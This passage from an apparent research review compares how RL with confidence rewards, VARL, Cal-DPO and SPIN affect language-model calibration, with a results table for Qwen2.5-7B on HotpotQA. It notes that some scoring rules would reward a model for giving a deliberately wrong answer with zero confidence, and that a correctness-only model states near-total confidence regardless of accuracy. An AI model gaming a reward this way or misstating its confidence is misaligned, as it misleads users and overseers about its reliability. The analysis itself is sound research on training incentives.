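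With a logarithmic penalty, the same honest answer would earn about −0.07. The model could score higher by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which earns 0.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. They removed some of the evidence so the model would face real uncertainty. The table also gives averages over six other question sets.

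| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding correctness alone reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA but increased it elsewhere. In both cases, the trained model's ECE equaled the share of questions it got wrong, as it would if its confidence were always 100%. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The full reward nearly eliminated the error on HotpotQA, but ECE elsewhere was still high at 0.21. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

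The researchers also tested whether writing about uncertainty improves calibration by itself, which bears on SPIN's disclaimers. When they told the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward, which penalises misplaced confidence, reached 0.09 even without writing such an analysis.

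VARL has no such penalty. Damani and colleagues multiply the checker's verdict by the discriminator's score, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer that looks the same. Adding the Brier penalty at full strength could give the model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. If the discriminator's score is 0.5, an answer with a 40 percent chance of being right earns 0.20 on average before the penalty and loses 0.24 to it, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn more. A penalty weight below 0.5 would remove that incentive, as long as the discriminator's score stayed near 0.5.

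### Calibrating the implicit reward

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, use "calibration" in a different sense. They want the implicit reward to have the right size, so that DPO can't succeed merely by lowering the rejected answer faster than the chosen one. When only preference labels are available, they add two terms to a version of the DPO loss without $\beta$:

$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w|x)}{p_0(y_w|x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2+\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l|x)}{p_0(y_l|x)}+\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

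If $\beta$ is 0.1, the targets are 5 and −5, which would make the chosen answer about 150 times more likely and the rejected one about 150 times less likely. Starting from the same chat model as SPIN, ordinary DPO pushed the chosen answers' rewards below zero and lowered the GSM8K score from 28.13 to 21.76. Cal-DPO's added terms countered this likelihood displacement, keeping the chosen answers' rewards positive and raising the score to 34.87.

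Treating a model's own outputs as negatives doesn't directly repair its confidence in facts. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues make this distinction, and they don't report calibration error in their main results. They also present it as an advantage that their method concentrates probability on high-reward answers, which could make distributional calibration worse. If all of the model's own answers were labeled negative, the training targets would depend on who wrote an answer rather than on whether it was true.

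### The missing measurement

No known study measures expected calibration error (ECE) before and after training that treats all of a model's own outputs as negatives, in either self-play or adversarial training. Chen and colleagues, Alami and colleagues, and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* evaluate their models mainly by benchmark scores. VARL's comparison with human stories concerns the distribution of styles, not calibration.

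SPIN at its usual settings is more likely to produce overconfidence. Its loss has the same form as DPO's, and a small $\beta$ encourages overshoot. SPIN's chat model is also derived from Mistral-7B, whose DPO-trained version had the largest error in the multiple-choice tests. However, fresh negatives should cause less squeezing than the fixed pairs in ordinary DPO, which might limit the damage.

VARL's effect on calibration is harder to predict. Its checker doesn't penalise confident guesses, but its discriminator could discourage a model from sounding certain more often than people do. Even then, the model would learn to express doubt as often as people do, which may not match how often it is wrong.
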